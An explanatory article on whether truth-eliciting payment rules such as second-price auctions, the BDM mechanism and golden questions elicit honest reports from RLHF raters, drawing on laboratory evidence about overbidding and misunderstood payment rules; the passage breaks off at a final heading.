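# Do truth-eliciting payments work on AI raters who misunderstand them?

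## What is a truth-eliciting payment, and why would anyone use one on AI raters?

A truth-eliciting payment, or truth-eliciting mechanism, is a rule that ties what people earn or receive to what they report, so that, at least in theory, they do best by reporting honestly. Economists use these rules to run auctions, match students with schools, and find out what participants in an experiment believe. In each case, the people reporting know something the organizer does not, such as how much a lamp is worth to them or how likely they think it is to rain.

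Companies that build AI models are in much the same position with their raters, the people they pay to judge AI outputs, usually by choosing the better of two answers. A rater knows which answer she thinks is better and how closely she read them, but the company sees only her click. *Users as Annotators* (2025) places this problem in a small field called annotation mechanism design, which studies how a payer can get self-interested raters to serve the payer's goals when the raters know more than the payer does. Researchers have proposed several schemes for doing this with AI feedback.

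### From a rating to a trained model

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word across a huge body of text, then train it further on example answers written by people. They seldom stop there, according to Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, because good example answers are expensive and qualities like tone or politeness rarely have one correct version. Most people also find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such comparisons to train the model.

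Their running example comes from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback. A user asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change, so the user should check a recent source. The rater preferred the second answer, and the dataset stores the question, the preferred answer and the rejected one.

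From many thousands of such records developers fit a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. They usually take a pretrained language model, remove its last layer, and put in its place one that outputs a single number. Then they adjust the whole thing until its scores predict the raters' choices as well as possible. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry-Luce model:

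P(rater prefers B to A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of B − score of A))

If the gap is zero, raters choose B half the time. They choose B about 73 percent of the time when the gap is 1, and about 90 percent when it is 2.2. The predictions depend only on the gaps, so adding ten to every score would change none of them.

In the last stage, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, because the language model can learn to exploit flaws in the reward model. Direct preference optimization, a popular alternative, skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the raters' choices. Under both methods, the trained model generalizes from the raters' choices, including their mistakes, to questions no rater saw.

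Human raters no longer supply all of this feedback. In some pipelines a language model does the ranking, which costs much less, as Coyne notes in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026). But companies still pay people for the work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 lists "preference selection" first among the tasks the company gives to workers on data work platforms.

### What flat pay leaves out

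The simplest way to pay a rater is a fixed amount per task or per hour. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, write that the current system relies on an honor code or on cumbersome checks by experts. They model a rater as weighing the value of her wage against the effort of earning it. Under flat pay she earns the same however hard she works, so she does best by working as little as she can get away with.

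In one version of their model, the rater is committed with some probability and chooses according to her real opinion. Otherwise, she picks at random. Suppose careful raters would choose answer B 90 percent of the time. If they flip a coin on half of their tasks, B's share falls to 70 percent, and the score gap that fits the data falls from about 2.2 to about 0.85. The reward model then treats a clear difference in quality as a modest one, even though the raters' opinions haven't changed.

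A company cannot easily catch careless rating. Unlike the label for a photograph of a cat, a judgment about language may have no single correct answer, so a rater who disagrees with the others may be careless or may have different taste. The company also cannot judge her by the quality of the finished model, because the training data mixes her work with that of many other people and now also with the output of other AI models.

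Flat pay gives a rater no financial incentive to be honest, just as it gives her none to be careful, because she earns the same for either answer. Many raters are presumably honest anyway, but a payer who doesn't want to rely on goodwill alone needs a payment that depends on the report.

### Incentive compatibility and dominant strategies

Economists call a mechanism incentive compatible when reporting honestly is the reporter's best choice, given stated assumptions about what she wants and how she reasons. A dominant strategy meets a stronger condition, because it does at least as well as any other choice no matter what other people do or how chance events turn out.

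Li (2024) illustrates the point in *Designing Simple Mechanisms* with a second-price auction, in which everyone submits a sealed bid and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. A bidder who values the object at $40 might wonder whether to bid $50.

- If the highest rival bid is $30, she wins with either bid and pays $30.
- If it is $60, she loses with either bid.
- If it is $45, the honest bid loses and costs her nothing, while the $50 bid wins her a $40 object for $45.

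Bidding low does not help either. If she bid $35, she would lose to a rival who bid $38 and miss a gain of $2. No bid ever does better for her than $40, so bidding her true value is a dominant strategy. Mechanisms with this property are also called "strategy-proof".

Under many incentive compatible rules, honesty pays best only on average. Suppose a company pays a rater $1 if she correctly says whether a factual claim is true, and she thinks the claim is 70 percent likely to be true. The honest answer, "true", earns her 70 cents on average, and "false" earns her 30. But if the claim turns out to be false, the dishonest answer would have earned her the dollar.

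Some evidence supports using such rules. *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2022) cites experiments on stated beliefs in which incentive-compatible payments outperformed incompatible ones, and both outperformed no incentive. Those experiments did not involve AI raters.

### Three sources of wrong reports

A rater may put in too little effort. Paying for accuracy can help, but it works less well when the rater has an AI assistant. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) points out that if the assistant is already very reliable, extra effort barely raises the rater's expected bonus. Suppose the assistant is right 95 percent of the time and careful checking would raise that to 98 percent. A rater who accepts every suggestion then loses only three percent of the bonus and avoids nearly all of the work.

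Another rater may work hard and misreport on purpose, because she cares about how the finished model behaves. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, observe that averaging everyone's feedback does not identify the most accurate raters when others are pulling the result toward their own tastes. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove that several existing RLHF methods are not strategy-proof, and that in the worst case one strategic rater can ruin the result for everybody. How much a rater can distort the result depends on what she controls. According to *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), RLHF becomes strategy-proof in the limiting case where raters can change only which answer they choose, and not how consistently they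 choose it.

The wish to steer has shown up in experiments. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the split. Participants who were told that their choices would train an AI proposer changed their behavior to teach it fairness, whether or not they stood to benefit from the training. According to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants, and some gave up a few dollars to get a fair split. The participants were playing a game rather than comparing answers as paid raters, so the study shows that the motive exists but not how common it is in rating work.

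The remaining source of error, and the one that matters here, is misunderstanding the payment rule. A rater may pay attention, have no wish to steer anything, and want only to earn as much as possible, yet still report something false because she has the rule wrong. The bidder who offers $50 for a $40 object to "improve her chances" makes this kind of mistake. Economists call it a game form misconception, meaning a mistaken belief about how one's choices lead to outcomes.

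People also misreport their preferences outside the laboratory, even when a lot is at stake. Li describes the clearinghouse that matches graduates of American medical schools to their first jobs. Its current algorithm is incentive compatible for all practical purposes, and the organizers tell applicants to rank jobs in the order they prefer them. In a survey, 17 percent of applicants said they had submitted a different order. In Hungary and Israel, some students ranked a degree program without a scholarship above the same program with one, although the scholarship was worth thousands of euros. Some applicants may have had good reason for distrust rather than being confused, because the American clearinghouse once wrongly told applicants that honesty was their best policy under an older algorithm.

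The three errors look much alike in the data and need different remedies. A larger bonus may make a lazy rater work harder, but it could just as well make a rater who misreads the rule pursue the wrong strategy more carefully. Flat pay has no such rule to misread, so a company that replaces it with a truth-eliciting payment takes on a new risk.

### What counts as an honest report

Using truth-eliciting payments assumes that the rater has a truth to report, and what that truth is depends on the question. Coyne distinguishes raters who extend the designers' judgment to new cases, those who supply independent evidence about a fact or community opinion, and those who have some authority of their own to decide how a model should behave.

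OpenAI's 2022 work on InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, is a clear case of extension. The researchers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". They wrote the instructions, answered questions about hard cases in a chat room, and used a soft cutoff of 75 percent agreement with their own labels in selecting raters. Under guidelines like these, an honest report is the rater's best judgment of what the guidelines require, even when she dislikes the answer they favor, so a report of her own taste is wrong even if it is sincere.

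When the question is instead "which answer do you prefer?", an honest rater names the answer she likes better, and a rater who guesses at company policy is misreporting. Anthropic's researchers came closer to asking this in 2022, when they "let our crowdworkers interpret these concepts as they see fit", referring to helpfulness and harmlessness. Coyne reads that as a request for independent evidence.

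Many instructions don't make clear whose standards raters should apply. InstructGPT's raters were told that their job was to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne doubts that a rater could tell from this whether to apply company policy, her own view or the standards of her community. A payment rule can't resolve this ambiguity, because it can only reward a rater for answering the question she thinks she was asked.

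Sometimes a rater may have no preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on sixty years of survey research in which people answered questions without holding a stable opinion, or made one up on the spot. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from their data, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6 percent of prompts. They accept that many comparisons rest on stable preferences, especially those between a clearly good answer and a clearly bad one. They worry about contested and value-laden questions, where raters may be unable to follow the instruction "report your true preference".

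### Which mechanism goes with which question

Different questions call for different mechanisms.

| What the payer asks for | Example | Mechanism | How the payment works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of preference | How much is it worth to you to have answer B instead of A? | Second-price auction | The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid |
| Strength of preference | The same question, put to one rater alone | Becker-DeGroot-Marschak (BDM) mechanism | A random price sets the terms; the rater buys only if her stated value is at least that high |
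| Confidence in a checkable claim | How likely is it that this citation is real? | Proper scoring rule | Pay depends on the stated probability and on the truth; average pay is highest when she states the probability she believes |
| Opinion with no checkable answer | Is this reply condescending? | Peer prediction | Pay depends on how her report compares with other raters' reports |
| Plain choice between two outputs | Which answer is better? | Flat pay with golden questions | Pay is fixed, but hidden tasks with known answers check her work |

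The last row differs from the others because a golden question tests care and does not elicit a private opinion. Liu, Cai and colleagues pay the rater a base wage, plus a fixed bonus if her answers to the hidden golden questions pass a statistical test. They conclude that good golden questions have highly certain answers and look like the ordinary tasks around them. Coyne's distinction limits where such questions are appropriate. The designers' labels are a fair test of a rater who is supposed to judge as the designers would, but if the company wants her own preference, the same test penalizes her for honestly disagreeing.

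### When do incentives work on real people?

Every incentive compatibility proof starts from assumptions about the reporter, and the reporter may not fit them. Danz and colleagues therefore ask for behavioral incentive compatibility as well, meaning that the incentives lead actual people to report honestly. They set out two conditions, which they describe as weak:

1. Information about the incentives should increase honest reporting.
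2. Most people, when offered the bare incentives as a plain choice, should pick the option that the theory calls best.

To check the first condition, an experimenter gives two groups the same task but tells only one of them the details of how reports determine payment. The experimenter has to know the honest answer, so they usually supply it, for instance by telling participants the exact odds of an event and then asking for those odds. If the better-informed group reports less honestly, something other than the incentives was keeping the other group honest. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024), in *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, call this test indirect because it looks at behavior inside the mechanism.

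A direct test, which matches the second condition, has people choose between the possible payoffs without asking them for a report. Under the one-dollar rule for factual claims, a rater who is 70 percent sure is choosing between a 70 percent chance of a dollar and a 30 percent chance. Described that way, the choice is easy, and nearly everyone would probably take the better chance. Rules that ask for an exact probability offer many more options, and neighboring ones can be almost equally good. Danz and colleagues applied both tests to a leading rule of that kind, the binarized scoring rule, and it failed both.

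## Why do people bid above their value in second-price auctions?

A second-price auction ought to be an easier test of honest reporting than a scoring rule, because bidding one's true value is a dominant strategy. The economist William Vickrey proposed the format in 1961. Kagel explains that Vickrey wanted to remove a dilemma bidders face in a first-price auction, where the winner pays her own bid. A lower bid earns her more if she wins but makes winning less likely. In a second-price auction, the winner pays the second-highest bid, so lowering her own bid cannot lower her price.

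### Why the honest bid is dominant

The reasoning behind Li's $40 example works for any value. Call the bidder's value v and the highest rival bid m. She earns v − m if she wins and nothing otherwise. Her own bid does not appear in v − m, so it affects only whether she wins. Winning earns her a profit when m is below v and loses her money when m is above it. A bid of v wins in the first case and loses in the second, so no other bid does better. If m equals v, she earns zero whether she wins or loses. The result does not depend on probabilities, the number of rivals, or how sensibly the rivals bid.

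### How little a mistake costs

The proof shows that overbidding is a mistake, but the expected loss can be small. Suppose a bidder values an object at $10 and bids $12 against one rival, whose bid is equally likely to fall anywhere between $0 and $20. Her extra $2 changes the outcome only if the rival bids between $10 and $12, which happens 10 percent of the time. She then pays $11 on average and loses $1, so overbidding costs her an average of 10 cents per auction.

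If she bid honestly, she would win half the time at an average price of $5, for an expected profit of $2.50. Bidding 20 percent above her value reduces that profit by 4 percent, to $2.40.

In this example, an overbid of d dollars costs d²/40 on average, because it changes the outcome with probability d/20 and then costs an average of d/2. A $1 overbid costs 2.5 cents and a $4 overbid costs 40 cents. Economists call such incentives flat because sizeable misreports reduce expected earnings very little. But although a $2 overbid costs the bidder only a dime, it gives anyone trying to learn her value from her bid a figure that is $2 too high.

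### What bidders did

In *Information Impact and Allocation Rules in Auctions with Affiliated Private Values*, Levin, Kagel and Harstad (1987) tested the second-price rule in a laboratory. Each bidder knew exactly what the object was worth to her, but a high value for one bidder made high values for the others more likely. According to EconPort's *English Auction and Second-Price Sealed-Bid Auction*, after each auction the experimenter wrote all the bids on a blackboard in descending order, marked the highest and posted the winner's profit. Even so, Levin and colleagues found that prices persistently exceeded the predicted level, by about 11 percent on average.

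*Independent Private Value Auctions* (Kagel and Levin, 1993) used a simpler setting, in which one bidder's value carried no information about anyone else's. The participants were MBA students and advanced economics undergraduates at the University of Houston. Five or ten people bid for one object in each auction. Before each auction, the experimenters drew every bidder a new value between $0 and $28.30, with all amounts equally likely. Each participant started with $10 to cover some losses, and after every auction they all saw each bid listed beside the bidder's value.

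Thirty percent of bids were honest, meaning within five cents of the bidder's value, while 62 percent were too high and 8 percent were too low. Overbids made up 67 percent of bids in the groups of five and 58 percent in the groups of ten. Participants mostly added a fixed amount to their value, whether the value was high or low. In some earlier experiments, bidders soon settled on bidding their values, but Kagel and Levin point out that those experiments did not allow bids above value.

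The Houston students' bids responded to the price rule in the direction theory predicts. In first-price auctions, about 90 percent of bids were below value. In an invented third-price auction, where the winner pays the third-highest bid and bidders should in theory bid above value, more than 80 percent of bids were above value. A bidder who mistook the second-price rule for a first-price one would have bid too low. That confusion matters for the BDM mechanism, but it can't explain why most second-price bids were too high.

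How often people bid honestly varies between experiments. *Auctions* (Kagel and Levin, 2008), a survey of later work, reports a highest rate of 77 percent, in auctions with four bidders, rising to 85 percent in the last ten rounds. In another experiment in the survey, 46 percent of bids were honest and 40 percent were overbids. Overbidding is therefore not inevitable, but a payer can't count on the higher rates of honest bidding.

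### Does experience help?

Few of the Houston students learned to bid their values through practice within a session. Only 2 of 21 bid exactly their value in each of the last five or more auctions. Kagel and Levin also found no sign that people who had lost money switched to bidding their values for the rest of the session.

Economists who later re-analyzed the same data found that efficiency rose over time, but the frequency of overbidding stayed the same. An auction is efficient when the object goes to the person who values it most. Efficiency probably rose because participants learned to bid more like each other, which made their overbids less variable.

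Suppose two bidders value an object at $20 and $17. If both overbid by $1, the first bidder still wins but pays $18 instead of $17. If only the second overbids, by $4, the second wins even though the first values the object more. A group can therefore get better at ranking its members by value without reporting those values any more accurately.

Students in laboratory experiments may overbid because they are new to auctions. Garratt, Walker and Wooders (2011), in *Behavior in second-price auctions by highly experienced eBay buyers and sellers*, tested this by running sealed-bid second-price auctions over the internet with seasoned eBay traders, who were used to a similar but not identical format. The traders dealt in Morgan silver dollars, a collectible coin, and the experimenters assigned them values in the range that such coins sell for. They bid in groups of five and could lose some or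 all of a $15 participation fee.

Only 21 percent of the traders' bids were honest, compared with 27 percent in Houston's groups of five, while 41 percent were too low and 38 percent too high. Traders who had only bought on eBay overbid more often than they underbid (45 against 30 percent), while those who had also sold there underbid more often (51 against 32 percent). Kagel and Levin suggest in their survey that sellers underbid out of habit, because someone who buys coins to resell makes money only by paying less than the coins are worth. The statistical evidence for a difference between buyers and sellers was fairly weak, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

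Four bids in five were too high or too low, but the errors roughly offset each other, so average revenue was not significantly different from what honest bidding would have produced. A payer who checked only the average would have concluded that the mechanism was working. Efficiency, however, was substantially lower than in earlier laboratory experiments.

### An illusion about the price

Levin and colleagues suggested in 1987 that people overbid because of "the illusion that it improves the probability of winning with no real cost". Overbidding does raise the chance of winning, from 50 to 60 percent in the $10 example, but every additional win loses money or at best breaks even. To see this, a bidder has to set aside the auctions she would have won anyway and think only about those she wins because she overbid. Kagel and Levin doubt that many people naturally do this.

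Experience seldom prompts it either. Someone who keeps bidding $12 in the example wins six auctions in ten and profits in five of those six. A bid of $10 would have won those five too, but she sees no sign of that when she wins them. In Houston, winners lost money about a quarter of the time. Since most bidders don't win a given auction, a bidder in a group of five lost money in only 5 percent of the auctions she entered, and one in a group of ten in under 3 percent.

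An experiment by Cooper and Fang, which Kagel and Levin describe in their survey, supports the idea that overbidders don't understand the rule. Participants could pay for information about their rival's value. This information is useless to someone who knows that her own value is always her best bid, yet the people who overbid the most bought it more often. Participants were less likely to overbid after a costly mistake, but such mistakes were rare.

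If the illusion is about price, making the price visible should weaken it. In auctions where the price rises step by step, bidders do soon learn to drop out when it reaches their value.

### What happens when losses grow

If overbidding persists because it loses bidders so little money, larger losses should reduce it. *Optimistic Irrationality and Overbidding in Private Value Auctions* (Georganas, Levin and McGee, 2017) tested this with 150 students at Ohio State University. Each session had 60 paid auctions, with values between 0 and 100 units of an experimental currency. The experimenters multiplied any loss by 0.1, 1 or 20, changing the multiplier twice during the session and always announcing the current one. The multiplier doesn't affect the best bid, because bidders who bid their value never lose money.

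It had a large effect on actual bids. The table shows how far the average bid exceeded value, in currency units.

| Bidders per auction | Order of multipliers | Losses × 0.1 | Losses × 1 | Losses × 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1, 0.1, 20 | 7.5 | 2.8 | 1.1 |
| 6 | 1, 0.1, 20 | 7.5 | 4.1 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 1, 20, 0.1 | 4.6 | 4.0 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 20, 1, 0.1 | 5.6 | 2.4 | 1.1 |

Bids changed as soon as the multiplier did, before anyone had experienced the new losses. People don't seem to have learned much from earlier losses. Thirty-one bidders lost money under the normal rule in the sessions where the multiplier went from 1 to 0.1 to 20. Twenty-nine of them lost money again when losses shrank to a tenth.

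These participants cared about money and thought about risk, but most had evidently not discovered that one bid was always best, since anyone who had would have ignored the multiplier. The averages under the harshest penalty also make the bidding look more accurate than it was, because underbidding became more common and offset some of the overbids. Bankruptcy was more common among people who faced this penalty before they had any practice. In the sessions that began with losses multiplied by 20, 10 of 51 participants went bankrupt, nine of them within the first ten auctions, compared with 2 of 99 in the other sessions.

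A tournament in Kagel and Levin's survey supports the same conclusion. Ten people competed over 20 auctions for prizes from $120 for the highest total profit down to $5, so a few bad purchases could ruin a player's standing. Bids exceeded values by about 1 on average, compared with about 6 in ordinary auctions with the same range of values, 0 to 20. The average of 6 is unreliable because its standard deviation was 63, which suggests that a few enormous bids produced much of it.

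Flat incentives explain why mistakes persist, but not why most of them are overbids. In the $10 example, bidding $8 costs as much as bidding $12. Georganas and colleagues fitted models in which people make random errors, but less often when the errors cost more. Those models predicted far more underbidding than the students showed. The researchers' own model adds the 1987 illusion, in which bidders know that a higher bid can bring both gains and losses, but overrate the extra chance of winning, underrate the losses, or both. With small assumed biases, it predicts bids about 10 percent above value when losses are divided by ten, 5 percent under the normal rule, and 0.5 percent when losses are multiplied by twenty.

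### Do people just like winning?

Some bidders may enjoy winning for its own sake. If winning is worth an extra $1 to someone, her best bid is $1 above her assigned value, and she hasn't misunderstood anything. This would fit the fixed markups in Houston. It also fits the direction of the Ohio results, because bidders pay more for the pleasure of winning when losses are larger. Georganas and colleagues added a joy of winning to a standard model with random errors, and the combined model fitted their data slightly better overall than their own model did.

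Joy of winning explains the sizes of the overbids less well. If that joy is fixed, overbids should become ten times as large when losses shrink to a tenth, but in the first row of the table they rose only from 2.8 to 7.5. A more serious problem is that people stop overbidding in auctions where the price rises in front of them, although winning should be just as enjoyable in those auctions.

The same comparison is evidence against spite, meaning a wish to make the winner pay more. Spiteful overbidding should also be most common among people with low values, who are unlikely to win and so risk little by bidding high. But in Ohio, only 12 of the 867 bids between 95 and 100 came from people whose values were in the bottom quarter. Spite may matter more when bidders know each other's values, since overbidding rose sharply under that condition in the experiment with 77 percent honest bids.

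### Why shallow reasoning and risk aversion don't explain it

Level-k models describe people who reason only a few steps about what others will do. A level-0 player bids at random or bids her value. A level-1 player chooses the best response to level 0, a level-2 player the best response to level 1, and so on. In *Level-k Auctions*, Crawford and Iriberri (2005) use this idea to explain some overbidding in first-price auctions and in auctions where the object is worth the same unknown amount to everyone.

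The level-k model doesn't explain overbidding in second-price auctions in which bidders know their own values. Every player above level 0 bids her value, because that is the best response to any belief about her rivals, even a wrong one. The model also predicts no reaction to the loss multiplier, as Georganas and colleagues note. The bidders' main mistake must therefore be about how the rule turns bids into money, which makes it a game form misconception.

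Risk aversion fails to explain overbidding for a similar reason. In a first-price auction, a cautious bidder may raise her bid, accepting a smaller profit for a better chance of winning. She faces no such tradeoff in a second-price auction, because bidding her true value leaves her at least as well off as any other bid, whatever her rivals do. Anyone who prefers more money to less should therefore bid their true value, however they feel about risk. Overbidding adds risk, since a bidder can lose money only by bidding above her value.

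### What carries over to AI raters

None of these bidders was rating AI outputs, so any lesson for raters is an inference. But the bidders had advantages that a rater would probably lack. The experimenters told them their exact values, whereas a rater has to work out how much better one answer is than another. The Houston students also saw everyone's bids and values after each auction, while a rater might see only her earnings. The auction rule takes one sentence to state, and honesty is never the worse choice under it, yet 62 percent of bids were still above value after repeated play. A company therefore shouldn't assume that its raters will follow such a rule because someone has proved it incentive compatible.

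How much overbidding matters depends on what the company does with the bids. Suppose it asks raters to bid for the right to have their preferred answer used in training. If they all exaggerate by about the same amount, the rater who cares most still wins, although her bid overstates how much she cares. If some exaggerate and others don't, the company will give extra weight to the raters who misunderstood the auction.

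## Can the BDM mechanism recover a value that is already known?

An auction needs several bidders, but a company may want to know how strongly a single rater prefers one answer to another. The BDM mechanism, which Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak published in 1964, replaces the rival bidders with a random price. Economists often use it to measure how much people value goods that have no obvious price. They can test it on an object whose value they already know. If people misstate the value of a card worth exactly $2, there is little reason to trust what they report about things only they can value.

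### How the selling version works

In the selling version, the participant owns something and names the lowest price she would accept for it. With a card worth $2 and prices up to $6, the steps are:

1. The experimenter gives her the card and promises to pay her $2 for it at the end if she still has it.
2. She writes down her offer, meaning the lowest price at which she would sell.
3. The experimenter reveals a random price, with every amount from $0 to $6 equally likely.
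4. If the price is at least as high as her offer, she sells the card and receives the price, not her offer.
5. If the price is lower than her offer, she keeps the card and collects the $2.

In the buying version of the BDM mechanism, a participant states the most she would pay and buys at a randomly drawn price if it is no higher. Experimenters can also use the mechanism to elicit a probability by replacing the random price with a random chance of winning a prize.

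As in a second-price auction, honesty is a dominant strategy, because her offer determines whether she sells but not how much she receives.

### What a wrong offer costs

Call the card's value v, the offer b and the highest possible price P. Suppose she asks for more than the card is worth. As with an overbid in an auction, the mistake matters only when the price falls between v and b. She then keeps a card that she could have sold for more. That happens with probability (b − v)/P, and the gain she misses averages (b − v)/2, so

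expected loss = (b − v)² / 2P

The formula also holds for offers below v, where the mistake is to sell too cheaply. When v is $2 and P is $6, an honest offer earns $3.33 on average, and wrong offers cost the following amounts.

| Offer | Chance that the mistake matters | Expected loss | Share of honest earnings lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.50 | 8% | 2 cents | 0.6% |
| $3 | 17% | 8 cents | 2.5% |
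| $4 | 33% | 33 cents | 10% |
| $5 | 50% | 75 cents | 22.5% |
| $6 | 67% | $1.33 | 40% |

An offer of $3 is 50% more than the card is worth and costs 8 cents, so the incentive to offer the true value is as weak as in the auction examples. Raising the maximum price weakens it further. The same $3 offer costs 12.5 cents when prices go up to $4, and about 6 cents when they go up to $8.

### A card worth two dollars

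In *Misconceptions and Game Form Recognition*, Cason and Plott (2014) gave 245 students cards worth exactly $2 and asked for their offers. The price ceiling varied from $4 to $8. Each student wrote an offer on the front of the card, then turned it over and removed the tape covering the price. The students then did the same with a second card.

Only 16.7 percent of the offers on the first card were within five cents of $2. Some students improved on the second card, but still only 31.1 percent of offers were that close. Offers also rose with the price ceiling, although the card was always worth $2.

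Most students who made a mistake had no chance to see that it could cost them money. A wrong offer reduces earnings only when the price falls between $2 and the offer, and only 28 percent of these students uncovered such a price. The others earned exactly what an honest offer would have earned them at the same price.

### The right offer for the wrong game

Cason and Plott concluded that many of the students had mistaken the BDM for a first-price auction. A student who makes this mistake thinks that if she sells, she will be paid her own offer. She therefore believes that a higher offer would bring in more money but make a sale less likely.

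Her best offer under that belief is easy to work out. She expects to receive b with probability (P − b)/P, and otherwise to collect $2. Her expected earnings, as she sees them, are

2 × b/P + b × (P − b)/P

This is highest when b = (P + 2)/2. She would ask for $3 if the maximum price were $4, $4 if it were $6, and $5 if it were $8. Her offers rise with the maximum price, as the students' offers did, and her only error is misunderstanding the rule.

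She is also unlikely to think anything has gone wrong. With a $6 ceiling, she expects to earn $2.67 on average from an offer of $4. She actually earns $3.00 on average, because when she sells, she receives the posted price rather than her lower offer. An honest offer would have earned $3.33, but she has no reason to make that comparison.

Some students also said they should receive their own offer, which gave Cason and Plott some direct evidence of the misconception. They fitted a model in which some choices came from the misconception and the rest from a correct understanding, with random error in both, and estimated that the misconception accounted for about 65 percent of choices.

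### Do average offers fit?

The rise in offers with the ceiling is weaker evidence than it looks. Someone who picked an offer at random between zero and P would ask for P/2 on average, which also rises by 50 cents for every extra dollar on the ceiling. For a $2 card, the first-price formula gives an offer exactly $1 higher than this average, so one has to look at how high the offers are, as well as how fast they rise, to tell the two apart.

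A much larger experiment makes this possible. Drichoutis, Palma and Feldman (2024), in *Incentives and Payment Mechanisms in Preference Elicitation*, asked 2,575 online participants to sell cards worth $1 or $3, with price ceilings of $4, $5 and $6. Each participant made an offer for all six combinations of card and ceiling. The third column below shows the average offers implied by the paper's regression for participants who were certain to be paid for one randomly chosen card. The last two columns apply the formulas above, with the card's actual value in place of $2.

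| Card's value | Price ceiling | Average offer | Best offer under the first-price misconception | Average of random offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $4 | $1.48 | $2.50 | $2.00 |
| $1 | $5 | $1.67 | $3.00 | $2.50 |
| $1 | $6 | $1.90 | $3.50 | $3.00 |
| $3 | $4 | $2.71 | $3.50 | $2.00 |
| $3 | $5 | $2.92 | $4.00 | $2.50 |
| $3 | $6 | $3.17 | $4.50 | $3.00 |

Average offers rose by roughly 20 cents for each extra dollar on the ceiling, not 50. That alone would fit a group in which a large minority had the first-price misconception and everyone else was honest. But such a group's average offer would never be below a card's value, and the average offer for the $3 card was below $3 under the two lower ceilings. A pull toward the middle of the price range explains this better, because the middle is above the value of a $1 card and, when the ceiling is $4 or $5, below the value of a $3 card.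 The last row doesn't quite fit, since the middle of that range is exactly $3 and the average offer was 17 cents higher. Some participants may well have had the first-price misconception too.

### Testing the misconception against a real first-price auction

The working paper *Failure of the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism in inexperienced subjects* (Bull, Courty and colleagues, 2019) tests more directly whether students make bad offers in the BDM because they think it is a first-price auction. If so, they should make good offers when they really are in one. The researchers replicated the original errors, and their students did even worse than Cason and Plott's, with 7.9 percent of offers within five cents of $2 on the first card and 13.5 percent on the second. But the misconceptions that explained the BDM offers could not also explain the students' behavior in closely related tasks. The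 researchers concluded that, at a minimum, other misconceptions must be involved.

Students who saw the two tasks side by side treated them as the same, even though the instructions warned that they were different. This is still a failure to recognize the game, but it differs from the one Cason and Plott described, in which people mistake the BDM for a first-price auction and then play that auction well.

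Drichoutis and Nayga (2020), in *Game form recognition in preference elicitation, cognitive abilities and cognitive load*, tested how people choose offers when they have less attention to spare. They gave each of 269 students in Athens a card worth €5, with prices up to €8. Half the students sold the card through the BDM, where the best offer is €5, and half through a first-price version, where the best offer for someone indifferent to risk is €6.50. While reading the rules and choosing an offer, each student had to remember either one letter or a string of six, and could earn €8 for recalling them.

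When students had one letter to remember, about 15 percent of BDM offers were close to €5 and 2 percent were close to €6.50. When they had six letters to remember, 5 percent were close to €5 and 11 percent were close to €6.50. At first sight, distracted students seem to fall back on the first-price misconception.

Drichoutis and Nayga decided against that reading after fitting models of the kind Cason and Plott had used. The models include a parameter for how strongly a person's choices respond to expected earnings. At zero, every offer is equally likely. The estimate fell from 1.20 among students with one letter to 0.06, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, among those with six. The students with six letters seem to have been choosing more or less at random, and some random offers will be close to €6.50.

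The estimated share of students with the misconception depended heavily on how the model treated risk. When Drichoutis and Nayga assumed that the busy students were indifferent to risk, the model attributed nearly all of the students' choices to the misconception. When they used the risk aversion estimated from a separate survey of students at the university, it attributed none. Choices that are close to random provide little evidence for distinguishing two theories, so neither figure deserves much weight. However, when they applied the same method to Cason and Plott's data, the estimate stayed near 65 percent at every level of risk aversion they tried. Drichoutis and Nayga's results therefore count against the misconception as a general explanation, but not against Cason and Plott's account of their own students.

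Among BDM sellers, the effect of the load depended on the student's reasoning ability, which the researchers had measured with Raven's matrices, a test in which people complete visual patterns. Remembering six letters moved offers noticeably further from €5 among sellers with low scores but had no detectable effect on those with very high scores. In the first-price version, the load made no significant difference at any score. A payer who used the BDM with tired or distracted people might therefore get less accurate values from some of them than from others, and could mistake the errors for differences in taste.

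### Knowing the rule without seeing what follows from it

Being able to state the payment rule doesn't seem to be enough to make people offer the correct value. After the Athens students had seen the price, the researchers asked those who thought they had sold their card how much they would receive. In the BDM, 96 of 113 answers were the posted price, which was correct, and only 8 were the student's own offer. Some students may have worked out the rule only at that point, but the first-price mistake was evidently rare among them, and most of their offers were still wrong.

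The online experiment by Drichoutis and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Its participants read several worked examples and answered comprehension questions, and anyone who got one wrong saw an explanation and had to enter the right answer before continuing. The researchers also removed people who rushed through the instructions or failed both attention checks. After this training and screening, 15.5 percent of offers exactly matched the card's value and 31 percent were within a tenth of it.

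Because of these precautions, Drichoutis and colleagues doubt that misunderstanding explains their results. That is reasonable if misunderstanding means not knowing the rule. But a person can correctly say what happens when the price is $2.50 and her offer is $3 without realizing that her best offer is the card's value. Comprehension questions test whether she knows the rule, but to report honestly she has to realize that offering the card's value is best, or at least trust someone who does.

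### Did the money matter?

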